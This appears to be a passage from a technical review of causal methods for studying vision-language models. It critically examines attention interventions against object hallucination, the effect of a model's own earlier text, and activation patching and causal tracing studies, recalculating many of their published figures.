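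However, Zhou and colleagues define the combined effect as the change from replacing both kinds of attention in the same run. If that run gave +1.5, the combined effect would be −0.5 and the corrected difference would be +0.5, so the answer would still be "yes". The two calculations agree only if the two kinds of attention do not interact.

The CausalMM paper describes its method as back-door adjustment, with the model's priors as confounders of attention and answer. But a trained model's priors are fixed, so there are no different values to average over, just as there are none for confounding in the training data. CausalMM also doesn't need the adjustment, because it sets the attention directly and keeps the image and question the same.

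On POPE, CausalMM raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy in all nine combinations of image collection and sampling method. These are the error rates in the adversarial setting, in percent, calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Images | Present objects missed | False "yes" about absent objects |
|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | 27.9 → 21.6 | 14.8 → 11.0 |
| A-OKVQA | 21.4 → 15.1 | 30.1 → 29.2 |
| GQA | 20.9 → 14.7 | 28.8 → 26.2 |

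The method reduced object hallucination on MS COCO by about a quarter, but on the other two collections it mostly helped the model recognise objects that were there. Longer answers improved only slightly, with the overall score from GPT-4o as judge rising from 84.7 to 85.0. Of the four replacements, random maps gave the largest improvement, so they are the most useful choice for decoding, but they aren't necessarily the right baseline for measuring a causal effect.

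### Owl: attention to the image and attention to text

*Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies only attention inside the language model and splits it into two mediators, visual attention to the image tokens and textual attention to the question and the words written so far. In its causal graph, the image affects the output only through visual attention, and the text only through textual attention. The graph omits the value vectors, through which both can affect the output even when every attention weight is fixed.

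They raised each kind of attention separately. More visual attention reduced hallucinations but shortened the captions, while more textual attention lengthened the captions and increased hallucinations. These are real interventions, so attention clearly affects the captions. But the two mediators share one budget, and raising either one lowers the other unless the system prompt gives up all the weight. The two experiments may therefore be partly the same experiment in opposite directions. (A shorter caption also leaves less room for mistakes, which is a rival explanation for the first result.)

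The "total causal effect" in this study counts +1 for each caption in which hallucination falls and −1 for every other caption. If an intervention improves 30 captions out of 100 and leaves 70 unchanged, the result is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. An intervention that does nothing scores −1. Unlike the measure Huang and colleagues used for the pasted rabbit, this one can be negative, but it counts an unchanged caption the same as one in which hallucination rises.

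Their method, Owl, tracks a ratio in each layer:

VTACR = average weight per image token ÷ average weight per text token

Hallucinated words tended to have a lower visual-to-textual attention contribution ratio, which Yu and colleagues interpret as over-reliance on text. However, the ratio compares average attention per token, so it depends on the number of text tokens. If 500 image tokens share a weight of 0.20 and 50 text tokens share 0.10, the ratio is 0.2, but with 100 text tokens and the same shares, it is 0.4. Yu and colleagues also do not compare words at the same position in the caption, so this evidence has the same weakness as the attention averages that Zohrabi and colleagues examined.

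Owl runs the model twice for each word. One run raises visual attention and lowers textual attention, and the other does the reverse. The final score is

new score = (1 + λ) × log p(vision-favoured run) − λ × log p(text-favoured run)

with λ = 0.2. The changes are supposed to be stronger when the ratio is low, below a threshold taken from 2,000 hallucinated samples. As printed, the formula does the opposite. The adjustment is proportional to (ratio − threshold) ÷ threshold, which is negative whenever the ratio is below the threshold. For LLaVA-1.5, a ratio at half the threshold would lower the visual coefficient from 0.4 to 0.3. This may be a sign error in the paper and not in the code.

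The results on 500 MS COCO photographs, compared with greedy decoding (always taking the most likely word), were:

| Model | Captions with a hallucination (%) | CHAIRi (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 47.4 → 26.2 | 16.4 → 8.1 | 108.7 → 98.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.2 → 21.2 | 8.8 → 6.2 | 79.5 → 73.6 |
| Shikra | 51.9 → 29.3 | 16.9 → 9.7 | 118.9 → 108.2 |

In the same test, 35.8% of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained hallucinations with CausalMM, and the average caption length was 87.6. Owl reduced hallucination more and shortened the captions less. The figures are the best of 20 runs, which probably overstates the performance of any method whose results vary from run to run.

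Owl's POPE scores are harder to interpret. Owl and three of the four methods it is compared with scored higher on LLaVA-1.5 in the adversarial setting than in the random one, which is normally easier. In the same table, LLaVA-1.5's adversarial score is 76.6 with nucleus sampling, which picks randomly among likely words, and 80.2 with greedy decoding. This difference also matters for CausalMM, because its baseline samples words at random while its formula takes the highest-scoring word. The paper says all its experiments use sampling, but if they followed the formula, part of CausalMM's gain could come from the change in decoding.

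### Too little image or too much system prompt

VLMs are often biased towards "yes" in yes/no questions. The usual explanation is that they pay too little attention to the image. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, propose that the problem starts with the system prompt. Earlier work found that everything before the image, including the start-of-sequence token, often receives over 70% of the attention. Much of this attention goes to attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of weight but carry little meaning. On this account, the sinks take attention away from both the image and the question.

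The two explanations predict different results. If only the image lacks attention, moving weight to it should help most, wherever the weight comes from. If the system prompt is the problem, taking weight from it should help even when the weight goes to the question. Chan and colleagues tested this in layers 25 to 32, the last quarter of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They moved all of the system prompt's weight to the image and the question, in proportion to the weights those two already had, as in the third row of the invented example. The six benchmarks contain pairs of nearly identical prompts with opposite correct answers. All figures are percentages.

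| Benchmark | Correct answers that are "yes" | "Yes" rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 34.1 | 44.7 → 32.6 | 83.7 → 88.4 |
| HallusionBench | 42.2 | 89.8 → 59.6 | 45.6 → 53.3 |
| NaturalBench | 50.0 | 85.7 → 66.7 | 60.2 → 66.0 |
| SugarCrepe | 50.0 | 92.0 → 85.7 | 57.5 → 62.8 |
| Winoground | 50.0 | 95.4 → 75.4 | 53.4 → 57.9 |
| MME | 50.0 | 42.3 → 29.0 | 79.0 → 72.8 |

Simply deleting the system prompt's weights had almost no effect, lowering the "yes" rate on HallusionBench only from 89.8% to 89.3%. The system prompt's own contribution to the head's output therefore does not produce the "yes". The change comes from the extra weight on the image and the question.

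To find out which of the two matters, Chan and colleagues moved weight to one of them at a time. These are the results on HallusionBench:

| Weight moved | "Yes" rate (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 45.6 |
| From question to image | 83.4 | 47.2 |
| From system prompt to image | 65.8 | 51.5 |
| From system prompt to question | 39.1 | 58.0 |

The last row is strong evidence against the view that only the image lacks attention, because the "yes" rate fell most when the image received no extra attention. The comparison between the second and third rows is weaker evidence, because the system prompt has far more weight that can be moved. In the invented head, moving the question's weight to the image raises the image's weight from 0.20 to 0.30, while moving the system prompt's weight raises it to 0.90. The larger effect could therefore come from moving more weight. The accuracy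 of 58.0% is only 0.2 points above what a model would score on this benchmark by always answering "no".

Chan and colleagues suggest that attention to the system prompt makes the model rely on coarse impressions of the scene, which is enough for MME but not for prompts that differ in small details. They support this with POPE, where the intervention improved accuracy only in the adversarial setting, from 82.2% to 85.1%. A simpler explanation is that the intervention made the model say "no" more often in every setting, which raised accuracy only where there were many false "yes" answers to remove. The error rates, calculated from their accuracies and "yes" rates, fit this. False "yes" answers fell from 25.7% to 10.4% with adversarial objects, from 14.1% to 5.1% with popular ones and from 9.3% to 3.3% with random ones, while the share of present objects that the model missed roughly doubled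 in every setting, from about 10% to 19%. This explanation would also account for the loss on MME, where the model already said "yes" too rarely.

One of their examples suggests the same thing. The model was asked whether a picture of a pizza topped with strawberries shows a normal scene. The intervention changed its answer from "yes" to "no" but left its description much the same, with the topping described as unusual both times. As with the grey-image correction, comparing the attention transfer with a simple threshold shift would show whether the transfer does anything more.

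The results also depend on the model. LLaVA-NeXT-7B behaved much like LLaVA-1.5-7B, apart from a drop on MME from 75.7% to 40.6%. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, sharing out the system prompt's attention weight raised the "yes" rate on three of five benchmarks, although moving it all to the image or all to the question still improved accuracy on the two benchmarks tested. In Qwen2-VL-7B, accuracy never changed by more than 0.3 points. There is good evidence that late attention to the system prompt influences the "yes" rate of two 7-billion-parameter LLaVA models, but little evidence that it is a general cause.

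### Do visual signals fade after the early layers?

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine the two explanations in *CausalLens*. They report that visual signals fade after the early layers, while the system prompt and other text come to dominate, with 60% to 80% of the attention in deep layers. Their method splits each head's output into the parts that come from the system prompt, the image and the text. In layers 10 to 20, it strengthens the image part in heads that seem sensitive to the image and subtracts the system prompt's part.

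A model may still have the visual information when its later layers attend little to the image. Earlier layers may already have copied it into the hidden states of the question, where later layers can read it without attending to the image again. One of Chan and colleagues' attention transfers tests this by moving all the image's attention in layers 25 to 32 of LLaVA-1.5-7B to the system prompt. Accuracy on MME fell only from 78.98% to 78.85%, so the model hardly needed to attend to the image in its last eight layers to answer questions about it.

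Ji and colleagues chose the middle layers because they believe visual information turns into text there. The supplement to *CausalLens* compares interventions on the first, middle and last 30% of layers, using F1 on adversarial POPE questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 84.7, 85.2 and 84.9, and Qwen2-VL-7B scored 86.5, 86.7 and 86.3. The middle layers scored highest in both models, but such small differences only weakly support a critical transition in the middle of the network. The supplement also explains that "causal" in the paper means an intervention on the network's computation, and that the method selects heads by the variance of their attention, a statistical rule of thumb.

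*Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (Tang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) likewise raises attention to prominent image regions and suppresses attention to the system prompt and neighbouring text. When a method changes several things at once, an improvement can't show which of them caused the errors. In *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), several of Owl's creators have since moved away from what they call the "attention intensity assumption".

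### The model's own earlier words

A VLM writes one token at a time and reads each one back as input. The image can therefore affect a later word directly or through the words already on the page:

```
image --> earlier words --> next word
image --------------------> next word
```

A hallucination snowballs when an early mistake makes later mistakes more likely. A caption that wrongly mentions a cup might go on to mention a saucer, then a person having breakfast.

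Already written text is easier to set than attention. A researcher writes the beginning of the caption and lets the model continue, without overwriting anything inside the network. To keep later words in the same position, it is best to replace a word with one of similar length instead of deleting it.

Suppose a model describes many kitchens that contain neither cups nor saucers. In this invented example, 30% of the captions that falsely mention a cup later mention a saucer, compared with 8% of the other captions. The 22-point gap is not yet evidence of snowballing, because some kitchens may look more like a breakfast scene than others and so encourage both mistakes. The researcher then edits the captions and has the model write the rest again:

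| Captions | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrote "cup" by itself; researcher changes it to "kettle", which is present | 30% mention a saucer | 20% mention a saucer |
| Model did not write "cup"; researcher changes "kettle" to "cup" | 8% mention a saucer | 14% mention a saucer |

Removing the false statement lowers the rate of later errors by 10 points, and inserting one raises it by 6. The image stays the same in both cases, so both changes are effects of the earlier text. The effects differ in size because they were measured on different photographs, and photographs that led to the first mistake are probably also more likely to lead to later ones. Removal better tests how much the model's own mistakes matter, since the model may never have written the inserted statement itself.

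The attention studies do not answer this question. Owl groups the question and the earlier words together as text, so its finding that textual attention increases hallucination could come from either. Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Intervene-All-Paths*, separate the routes from the image to the question, from the image to the answer, and from text to text, and conclude that hallucinations do not have a single cause. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested long answers or conversations, where they say hallucinations accumulate severely. The false claims in DO-Bench show that text can lead a VLM to deny what is in the picture, but those claims came from the user, and they may affect a model more or less than its own earlier sentences do.

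### Edited rubrics, queries and program traces

Text-only models provide a more direct test of whether an answer follows from the text before it. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write an intermediate structure before giving a final answer. The structure was a marking rubric for a chemistry answer, a set of yes/no sub-questions about a claim, a query on a table, or a step-by-step trace of a short program. A fixed rule determines the correct final answer from each structure, so there is exactly one correct answer after any edit to the structure.

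For example, a program might double 3 and then add 1. The trace contains 6, then the output, 7. If the researchers change the 6 to an 8, the trace now implies 9. If the model still answers 7, the edit did not change its answer, probably because it recomputed the answer from the program.

They edited the model's structure, correcting it if it was wrong and introducing an error if it was right. The table shows how often two of the larger models gave an answer that matched their own structure, and how often the answers matched both before and after the edit. All figures are percentages.

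| Task | Llama-3.1-70B: before → before and after | Qwen3-235B: before → before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry rubric | 70 → 64 | 83 → 70 |
| Sub-questions about a claim | 81 → 59 | 45 → 10 |
| Table query | 47 → 35 | 66 → 56 |
| Program trace | 60 → 43 | 74 → 16 |

Across the 12 models, the average drop was roughly 18 to 24 points on three of the tasks and 7 points on table queries. Agreement between an answer and the text before it is therefore poor evidence that the text produced the answer. Qwen3-235B's answers usually matched its program traces, but it rarely followed edited traces. Somov and colleagues suggest that stronger models can compute the output directly from the program. Rubric scores, which have to be computed by adding up the individual items, were less affected.

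A model may accept the edited rubric and then add it up wrongly, which explains some of the failures. When an external tool applied the rule, most of the gap disappeared, while stronger instructions helped only a little.

Answers followed the introduced errors more often than they followed the corrections. This suggests that edits can spoil a correct answer more easily than they can fix a wrong one. But the corrections apply only to cases the model originally got wrong. These cases are probably harder, which may explain part of the difference.

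Somov and colleagues call a model faithful if its answer follows the edit, even when the edit is false. For object hallucination, the opposite behaviour is often desirable. A VLM that has wrongly written "there is a cup" should check the photograph again rather than go on to describe a saucer. The program traces suggest that a model relies less on earlier text when it can get the answer from the original input, and an image could serve the same purpose. However, none of the 12 models took images, and reading a short program may be much easier than noticing that a photograph contains no cup.

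## Hidden states as mediators and how activation patching measures them

The attention transfers by Chan and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5-7B copies the visual information it needs into the text tokens' hidden states before its last eight layers. Activation patching can show which of these states carry that information.

### From single neurons to a map of the network

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought mediation analysis to the neurons and attention heads of language models. They studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early text-only model. After the words "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. Their outcome is the first number divided by the second, here 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised it to 13.1, and they express the total effect as a proportional change:

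13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

To measure how much of the effect of changing "nurse" to "man" goes through one neuron, researchers ran the model on the original sentence, with "nurse", but set the neuron to the value it takes on "man". The natural indirect effect is the resulting change in output compared with a normal run on the original sentence.

The neurons with the largest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer. This is not very surprising, because the two sentences differ in only one word and the researchers changed neurons only at that word's position. Replacing its whole embedding is the same as replacing the word. The result for attention heads is more informative. In sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", they changed "she" to "he" and measured which continuation the model preferred. In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing 10 of the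 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. But many heads reduced the effect, which lowered the figure for all 144 and made it easier for ten well-chosen heads to match.

Vig and colleagues also found that the sum of the heads' separate effects was close to their joint effect, differing by 0.7% to 11.3%. The direct and indirect effects also roughly added up to the total effect, which they call surprising in a nonlinear network. Other networks and tasks may behave differently.

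Meng and colleagues extended the search to every position and layer in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Their method, causal tracing, damages the input and then restores one hidden state at a time. For a photograph that contains a cup and the question "Is there a cup?", the procedure is:

1. Clean run: run the model on the original photograph, record the probability of "yes" and store every hidden state.
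2. Corrupted run: damage the photograph, keep the question the same and record the probability again.
3. Restored run: repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite the hidden state at one position and layer with its stored clean value. Let the later layers compute as usual and record the probability.
4. Repeat step 3 for every position and layer of interest, then average over many photographs.

The three probabilities give

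total effect of the damage = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

recovery = indirect effect ÷ total effect

If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.30 and 0.60, the total effect is 0.60, the indirect effect is 0.30 and the recovery is 50%.

In the original study, Meng and colleagues used about 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. They corrupted the name of each fact's subject by adding random noise to its embeddings, ten times per prompt. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. The average probability of the correct answer was 27.0% in the clean run. In the corrupted run, restoring the most effective state at the last token of the subject's name brought it to 19.5%. Restoring the final hidden state at the final position fully recovers the clean answer, but this is uninformative about the network because the model always computes the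 next word from that state.

Dividing by the total effect makes models easier to compare. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this, and also compares two kinds of language model only on facts for which they have similar clean probabilities. The ratio becomes unstable when the damage barely changes the probability. If the clean probability is 0.90, the damaged probability 0.88 and the restored probability 0.92, the recovery is 200%, although restoring the state raised the probability by only four percentage points.

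A restored state can act through later attention heads, later MLPs or both. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) separates these paths with a method called severed causal tracing. The method restores a hidden state while keeping the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Any recovery that remains does not require the MLP outputs to change, so in mediation terms it is a direct effect of the restored state.

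### How to corrupt an image

The tokens to corrupt are clear in a sentence about a famous person but harder to choose in a photograph, where a cup may cover dozens of visual tokens and its surroundings may provide further evidence. Restoring one token rarely changes the output much, so researchers often restore a whole group.

The position of the image in the sequence also limits which hidden states researchers can usefully patch. If the visual tokens come after the system prompt, the system prompt's hidden states are the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring them has no effect. The question's hidden states also start out identical and differ only after some layer has copied image information into them. In a model with cross-attention, the language model has no hidden states for the image patches, so researchers patch what the cross-attention layers add at the text positions.

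There are several ways to damage the image:

| Corruption | What differs between the runs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | nearly everything visible | noisy images are unusual inputs |
| Blank image | everything visible | the model may respond to the blankness |
| Two real photographs, such as a puppy and a goat on grass | the object, and usually details of the background | objects occupy different places |
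| One photograph with an object replaced by an image generator | mostly the object | the edit may leave visible flaws |

The choice of corrupted picture affects what a large recovery means. If the corrupted picture is noise or a blank rectangle, patching in a hidden state may restore the answer because the state carries general information, such as that the picture shows a kitchen. If the original and corrupted pictures show a puppy and a goat on similar grass, the state has to carry information that distinguishes the two animals or the two photographs.

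*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) compared noise with matched pairs as ways to corrupt inputs to BLIP, an older VLM with cross-attention, and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Palit and colleagues had earlier built a tracing tool for BLIP that added Gaussian noise to the image embeddings, and they had concentrated on MLPs in the decoder. Golovanevsky and colleagues instead paired photographs that differ in one labelled property, which could be an object or action, the state of an object, or the emotion on a face. The model had to choose between two answers, such as "happy" and "angry". To corrupt the text, they replaced both answer options with wrong ones from another question.

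Patching with Gaussian noise identified only the final MLP layers as important, while patching with matched pairs identified earlier and middle ones. For BLIP, pairs made with an image generator gave much the same results as pairs of real photographs. Golovanevsky and colleagues consider matched pairs more reliable, partly because the results resemble those from corrupted text and from earlier work on language models. That resemblance is weak evidence, since nobody knows independently which layers matter, and VLMs might differ from text-only models. A better reason to trust the matched pairs is that both photographs are ordinary inputs. Golovanevsky and colleagues also cite Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) for the finding that noise on token embeddings can give illusory results.

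Visual tokens are hard to patch between two real photographs because the objects in them don't line up. The token that covers the puppy's ear in one picture may cover grass in the other, so copying it across would put an ear in the wrong place. Golovanevsky and colleagues avoided this by patching at text positions, such as the answer word or the token just before LLaVA's reply. Noise and edited photographs keep everything in place, so they are better suited to tracing the visual tokens themselves.

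Golovanevsky and colleagues used the matched pairs to find three important cross-attention heads in BLIP and seven heads in LLaVA that mattered for both image and text corruption. They describe one BLIP head as detecting objects and another as suppressing attention to them. Patching shows that these heads affect the answer, but the descriptions come from attention maps. In BLIP, the heads had larger effects under image corruption than under text corruption, up to about 20% compared with 6%. They suggest that BLIP relies more on images than on text. However, exchanging a puppy for a goat in the image is so different from exchanging both answer options in the text that the effects are hard to compare.

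### Restoring a clean value or inserting a corrupted one

Causal tracing tests whether a clean state is sufficient to restore the answer in a corrupted run, while inserting a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the clean state is necessary.

Suppose two hidden states, A and B, both carry evidence of a cup. In one invented network, either state is enough for a "yes". In another, the model needs both. The clean and corrupted runs have the same "yes" minus "no" logit differences in each network, and the researcher patches only A:

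| Run | Either state is enough | Both states are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | +2 | +2 |
| Corrupted | −2 | −2 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | +2 | −2 |
| Clean, with A corrupted | +2 | −2 |

In the first network, restoring A recovers the answer fully, but corrupting A does no damage. In the second, restoring A recovers nothing, but corrupting it removes the answer completely. Causal tracing would detect A only in the first network. Each test's result also applies only to the background used. For example, state A may be enough to produce the answer when the rest of the picture is noisy but not when it shows a garage.

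If the corrupted image is the baseline, restoring measures the natural indirect effect and inserting measures the total indirect effect. Whether a result is evidence of sufficiency or necessity also depends on which answer the researcher wants to explain. For example, Vig and colleagues put a neuron's "man" value into the "nurse" sentence. This tested whether the "man" value is enough to make the model prefer "he", and also whether the neuron's original value is necessary for the model to prefer "she".

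For object hallucination, the original photograph already produces the error, so the relevant tests are those described earlier, which exchange hidden states between the kitchen and the plain picture. Damaging a photograph of a real cup and restoring the correct "yes" instead identifies states that help the model recognise cups.

Like the mediated share, recovery depends on the scale used for the outcome, and the choice of scale can change how two states compare. Suppose the "yes" minus "no" logit difference is +5 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. Restoring one state raises it to −1, a recovery of 33% in logits and 26% in the probability of "yes". Restoring a second state as well raises it to +2, a recovery of 67% in logits and 88% in probability. On the probability scale, the second state looks more than twice as important as the first, although each raised the logit difference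 by 3.

Neither measure shows whether a state carries evidence of a cup or merely makes "yes" more likely. One could test this by restoring the same state and asking about a giraffe. If the score for "yes" rises just as much, the state probably carries little evidence of a cup.

### Tracing objects through LLaVA and Qwen-VL

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, applied the full procedure to LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, calling it Fine-grained Cross-modal Causal Tracing. They asked the models whether particular objects were present in 500 MS COCO images, choosing only objects that were. For the corrupted run, they added Gaussian noise to the entire image. They measured the probability of "yes" and reported the recovery as defined above.

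They divided the input into seven groups: visual tokens before, on and after the object; text tokens near the start of the question, on the object's name and near the end; and the last token. For each group, they restored the attention output, the MLP output or the whole hidden state at one of the 32 layers. This gives 7 × 3 × 32 = 672 possible restorations for each question.

Attention outputs at the last token in the middle layers had a strong effect. Attention from this token to the object's image region and to its name also rose sharply around layer 15. Li and colleagues conclude that the middle layers gather visual and textual information about the object at the last token, where the model produces its answer. The restoration experiment supports this conclusion better than the attention weights do, because it changes what the heads pass on and measures the result.

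They describe three stages in the MLPs (also called feed-forward layers):

- In early layers, the MLPs matter most at the object's visual tokens.
- In middle layers, they matter at the tokens of the object's name, where visual and textual information can combine.
- In late layers, they matter at the last token, which collects what the model needs for its answer.

The hidden states show a similar shift, from visual tokens in layers 0 to 10 to the last token in layers 18 to 31.

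Part of this pattern follows from the architecture. Before the first layer, the noise has changed only the visual tokens, so restoring text tokens there cannot help. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the last token alone, so restoring visual tokens there cannot help either. Any network that uses the image to answer the question must pass information from the visual tokens to the last token. The layer at which this happens is informative, and so is the effect of restoring the object's name, because the information could have gone directly to the last token.

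The experiment tests only the recognition of objects that are present, so it doesn't show where a false "yes" comes from or which components are specific to hallucination. It also doesn't rule out that some restored states raise the probability of "yes" for any object.

### Injecting middle layers into later ones

Li and colleagues used the map to design a correction, Intermediate Representation Injection. They suspect that visual detail fades on its way through the network, so they add middle-layer outputs to later layers. For the attention output a at the last token, the new value in a later layer is

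a(later) + λ × sum over source layers of [recovery(source) × a(source)]

The method then rescales the result to its original length. It does the same for the MLP outputs. It uses the three source layers with the highest recovery and ten target layers. It slows the model only slightly, from 36.0 to 36.5 milliseconds per token.

These are the results on adversarial POPE questions, in percentages. The error rates are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

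| Model | Accuracy | Present objects missed | False "yes" about absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.0 → 85.2 | 27.2 → 21.1 | 14.8 → 8.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 81.0 → 84.8 | 27.3 → 17.2 | 10.6 → 13.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.2 → 85.7 | 11.3 → 10.0 | 26.3 → 18.6 |

The method reduced object hallucination in the two LLaVA models, but in Qwen-VL-Chat it helped only with objects that were present. The calculated rates may be unreliable, however. POPE's three settings differ only in the absent objects, so a model should miss the same share of present objects in each. LLaVA-1.5 misses 27.2% in all three without the method, but 14.4%, 17.0% and 21.1% with it. Something else, such as the strength of the injection, probably differed between these tests.

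The caption results are stronger evidence. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucination fell from 52.8% to 34.6%, while the captions became slightly longer and mentioned slightly more of the real objects. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the share fell from 24.8% to 14.2%, although its POPE accuracy rose by only about half a point.

Li and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter, using LLaVA-1.5 on adversarial POPE:

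| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No injection | 78.96 |
| Full method | 85.17 |
| Attention outputs only | 84.93 |
| MLP outputs only | 85.07 |
| Whole hidden states instead | 84.50 |
| No weighting by recovery | 84.42 |
| First ten layers only | 78.46 |
| Last ten layers only | 80.42 |

The poor results for the first and last ten layers support the choice of middle layers. The detailed map seems less important, since ignoring the recovery weights lowers performance by less than a point. Using only the attention outputs or only the MLP outputs gives nearly the whole improvement, so the two are largely interchangeable here. Li and colleagues nevertheless interpret the small losses from omitting either one as evidence that both are critical.

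The injection's success is also only indirect evidence for the explanation behind it. Adding a middle-layer output to a later layer could help because visual detail had faded, or because it makes the model less likely to answer "yes", although in Qwen-VL-Chat it seems to have made "yes" more likely.

### Whole modules as mediators of gender bias

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, treated much larger parts of a network as mediators. They studied GLIP, which receives an image and a list of object names and marks where the objects are. It has an image encoder, a text encoder and a fusion module that lets the two exchange information. Instead of measuring whether a particular object was falsely detected, they measured how much the false detections differed between pictures of men and women:

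bias = sum over objects of |false positive rate for men − false positive rate for women|

The model falsely detected pets and furniture more often in pictures of women, and vehicles more often in pictures of men. On MS COCO, the bias score was 1.434. Masking the person's pixels lowered it to 0.967, a reduction of 32.6%. Replacing "man" or "woman" with "person" in the text lowered it to 1.212, a reduction of 15.5%. On the smaller PASCAL-SENTENCE collection, the reductions were 13.0% and 5.6%, and all four reductions are total effects.

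Part of the score is random variation, because taking absolute values makes chance differences look like bias. When Weng and colleagues split the male pictures at random into two groups, the score was 0.278 on MS COCO and 0.341 on PASCAL-SENTENCE. For female pictures, it was 0.359 and 0.381. The full score on PASCAL-SENTENCE was only 0.763.

To measure indirect effects, Weng and colleagues kept the original input and gave a module's attention heads the values they take when the person is masked or the gender word replaced. They began with the first layer and added later layers one at a time. Changing the image encoder's heads reproduced about 53% of the effect of masking the person, or roughly 0.25 on the bias scale, and changing the fusion module's heads reproduced up to 56%, or 0.260. These figures make the two modules' contributions about equal, although Weng and colleagues conclude that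 the image encoder contributes more. The shares also overlap, because image information passes through the encoder and then the fusion module, so the same effect can count towards both.

The image side had larger effects than the text side in every comparison. In the fusion module, for example, the effect was 0.260 for the masked image and 0.189 for the changed word. But masking a person also removes their clothes, posture and anything they are holding, while changing "woman" to "person" changes only one word. The results show that masking people reduces this bias more than changing the word does, but not that images are the main source of bias.

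To reduce the bias, Weng and colleagues then replaced faces with a face of the other gender and averaged the features of the original and edited images. This lowered the bias on MS COCO by 22.0%, while a similar method for text lowered it by 7.8%. The image method reduced detection accuracy only slightly, from 46.6 to 46.2 on the standard scale. This is evidence that one can reduce the bias through the image, whichever module contributes most.

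### Heads, directions and learned features

A whole module is easy to patch, but it contains so many computations that a large effect does little to explain how the model makes the error. Attention heads are smaller, but one head can serve several purposes. Golovanevsky and colleagues found that the BLIP head they associate with object suppression did something different with faces. Researchers have therefore looked for mediators that correspond more closely to concepts.

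In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted directions in the hidden state. To get a direction for "cat", they averaged the differences between the last-token hidden states for 100 pairs of images, each pair having one image with a cat and one without. They added this vector while the model processed another image to see whether the model would mention a cat, and subtracted it to see whether the model would stop mentioning a cat that was there. They call these tests of sufficiency and necessity.

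The experiments covered six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Adding the vector for an object at the best layer made the model mention the object in 40% to 65% of cases. Whether this effect was confined to a few layers depended on how it was measured. An index of its spread is close to 0 if the effect is concentrated in a few layers and close to 1 if it is even across layers. For objects, the index averaged 0.07 when the effect was measured by counting mentions and 0.93 when it was measured by the increase in the word's internal score. The same interventions could therefore support opposite claims about where the model stores objects.

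Subtraction produced an even clearer conflict. The models mentioned the object much less often, especially when the researchers intervened in deeper layers, but the object's internal score rose sharply. Deng and colleagues suggest that other parts of the model compensate by drawing on the image again, though they acknowledge that this is an inference. They also attribute the conflict to cross-attention layers, but Qwen3-VL, one of the models tested, does not use such layers to take in the image. Subtraction is also an imperfect test of necessity, because it shifts the state by the same amount every time and can push it well past the value it would have without the object.

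Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, used learned features instead. A transcoder is a small network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, using only a few features at a time. The researchers trained one for each layer of Gemma 3-4B-IT, each with 40,960 features, of which at most 64 are active at once. On average, the transcoders left about 5% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained, so a path traced through them only approximates what the model does.

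To test the features, they estimated how much each image patch contributed to a word and erased the highest-ranked patches. In the examples they show, this lowered the word's probability more than erasing patches chosen with sparse autoencoders, a related method that reproduces activations instead of computations. As a control, they attached an irrelevant photograph to questions such as "What is 20 + 30?", and erasing the patches changed almost nothing. This control cannot show that the method chose the right patches, because the answer does not depend on the photograph and erasing any other patches would probably have had as little effect.

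These experiments intervene on the image, using the features only to choose where. To measure a feature's indirect effect, a researcher would have to set the feature's value directly and run the rest of the model. The features are also not very specific. Only four of the 40,960 were active for a single word, and just over half were active for 21 to 100 words.

Damianos and colleagues then compared the paths through the transcoders for 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers. A classifier using five properties of these paths separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their random baseline scored 0.55, which gives some idea of the noise. Paths in hallucinated answers covered a shorter distance in the text, averaging 64.5 tokens compared with 69.6, though differences in question or answer length could partly explain this. The finding is a correlation,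 and the experiment did not test whether changing the paths would prevent a hallucination.

### The same method with speech

In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) applied causal tracing to SpiritLM, a model that accepts written and spoken language. They converted the factual prompts from the original tracing study to speech with a synthesiser. To corrupt the spoken prompts, they located the subject's name in each recording and added noise to the corresponding speech tokens. They then restored parts of the network as before.

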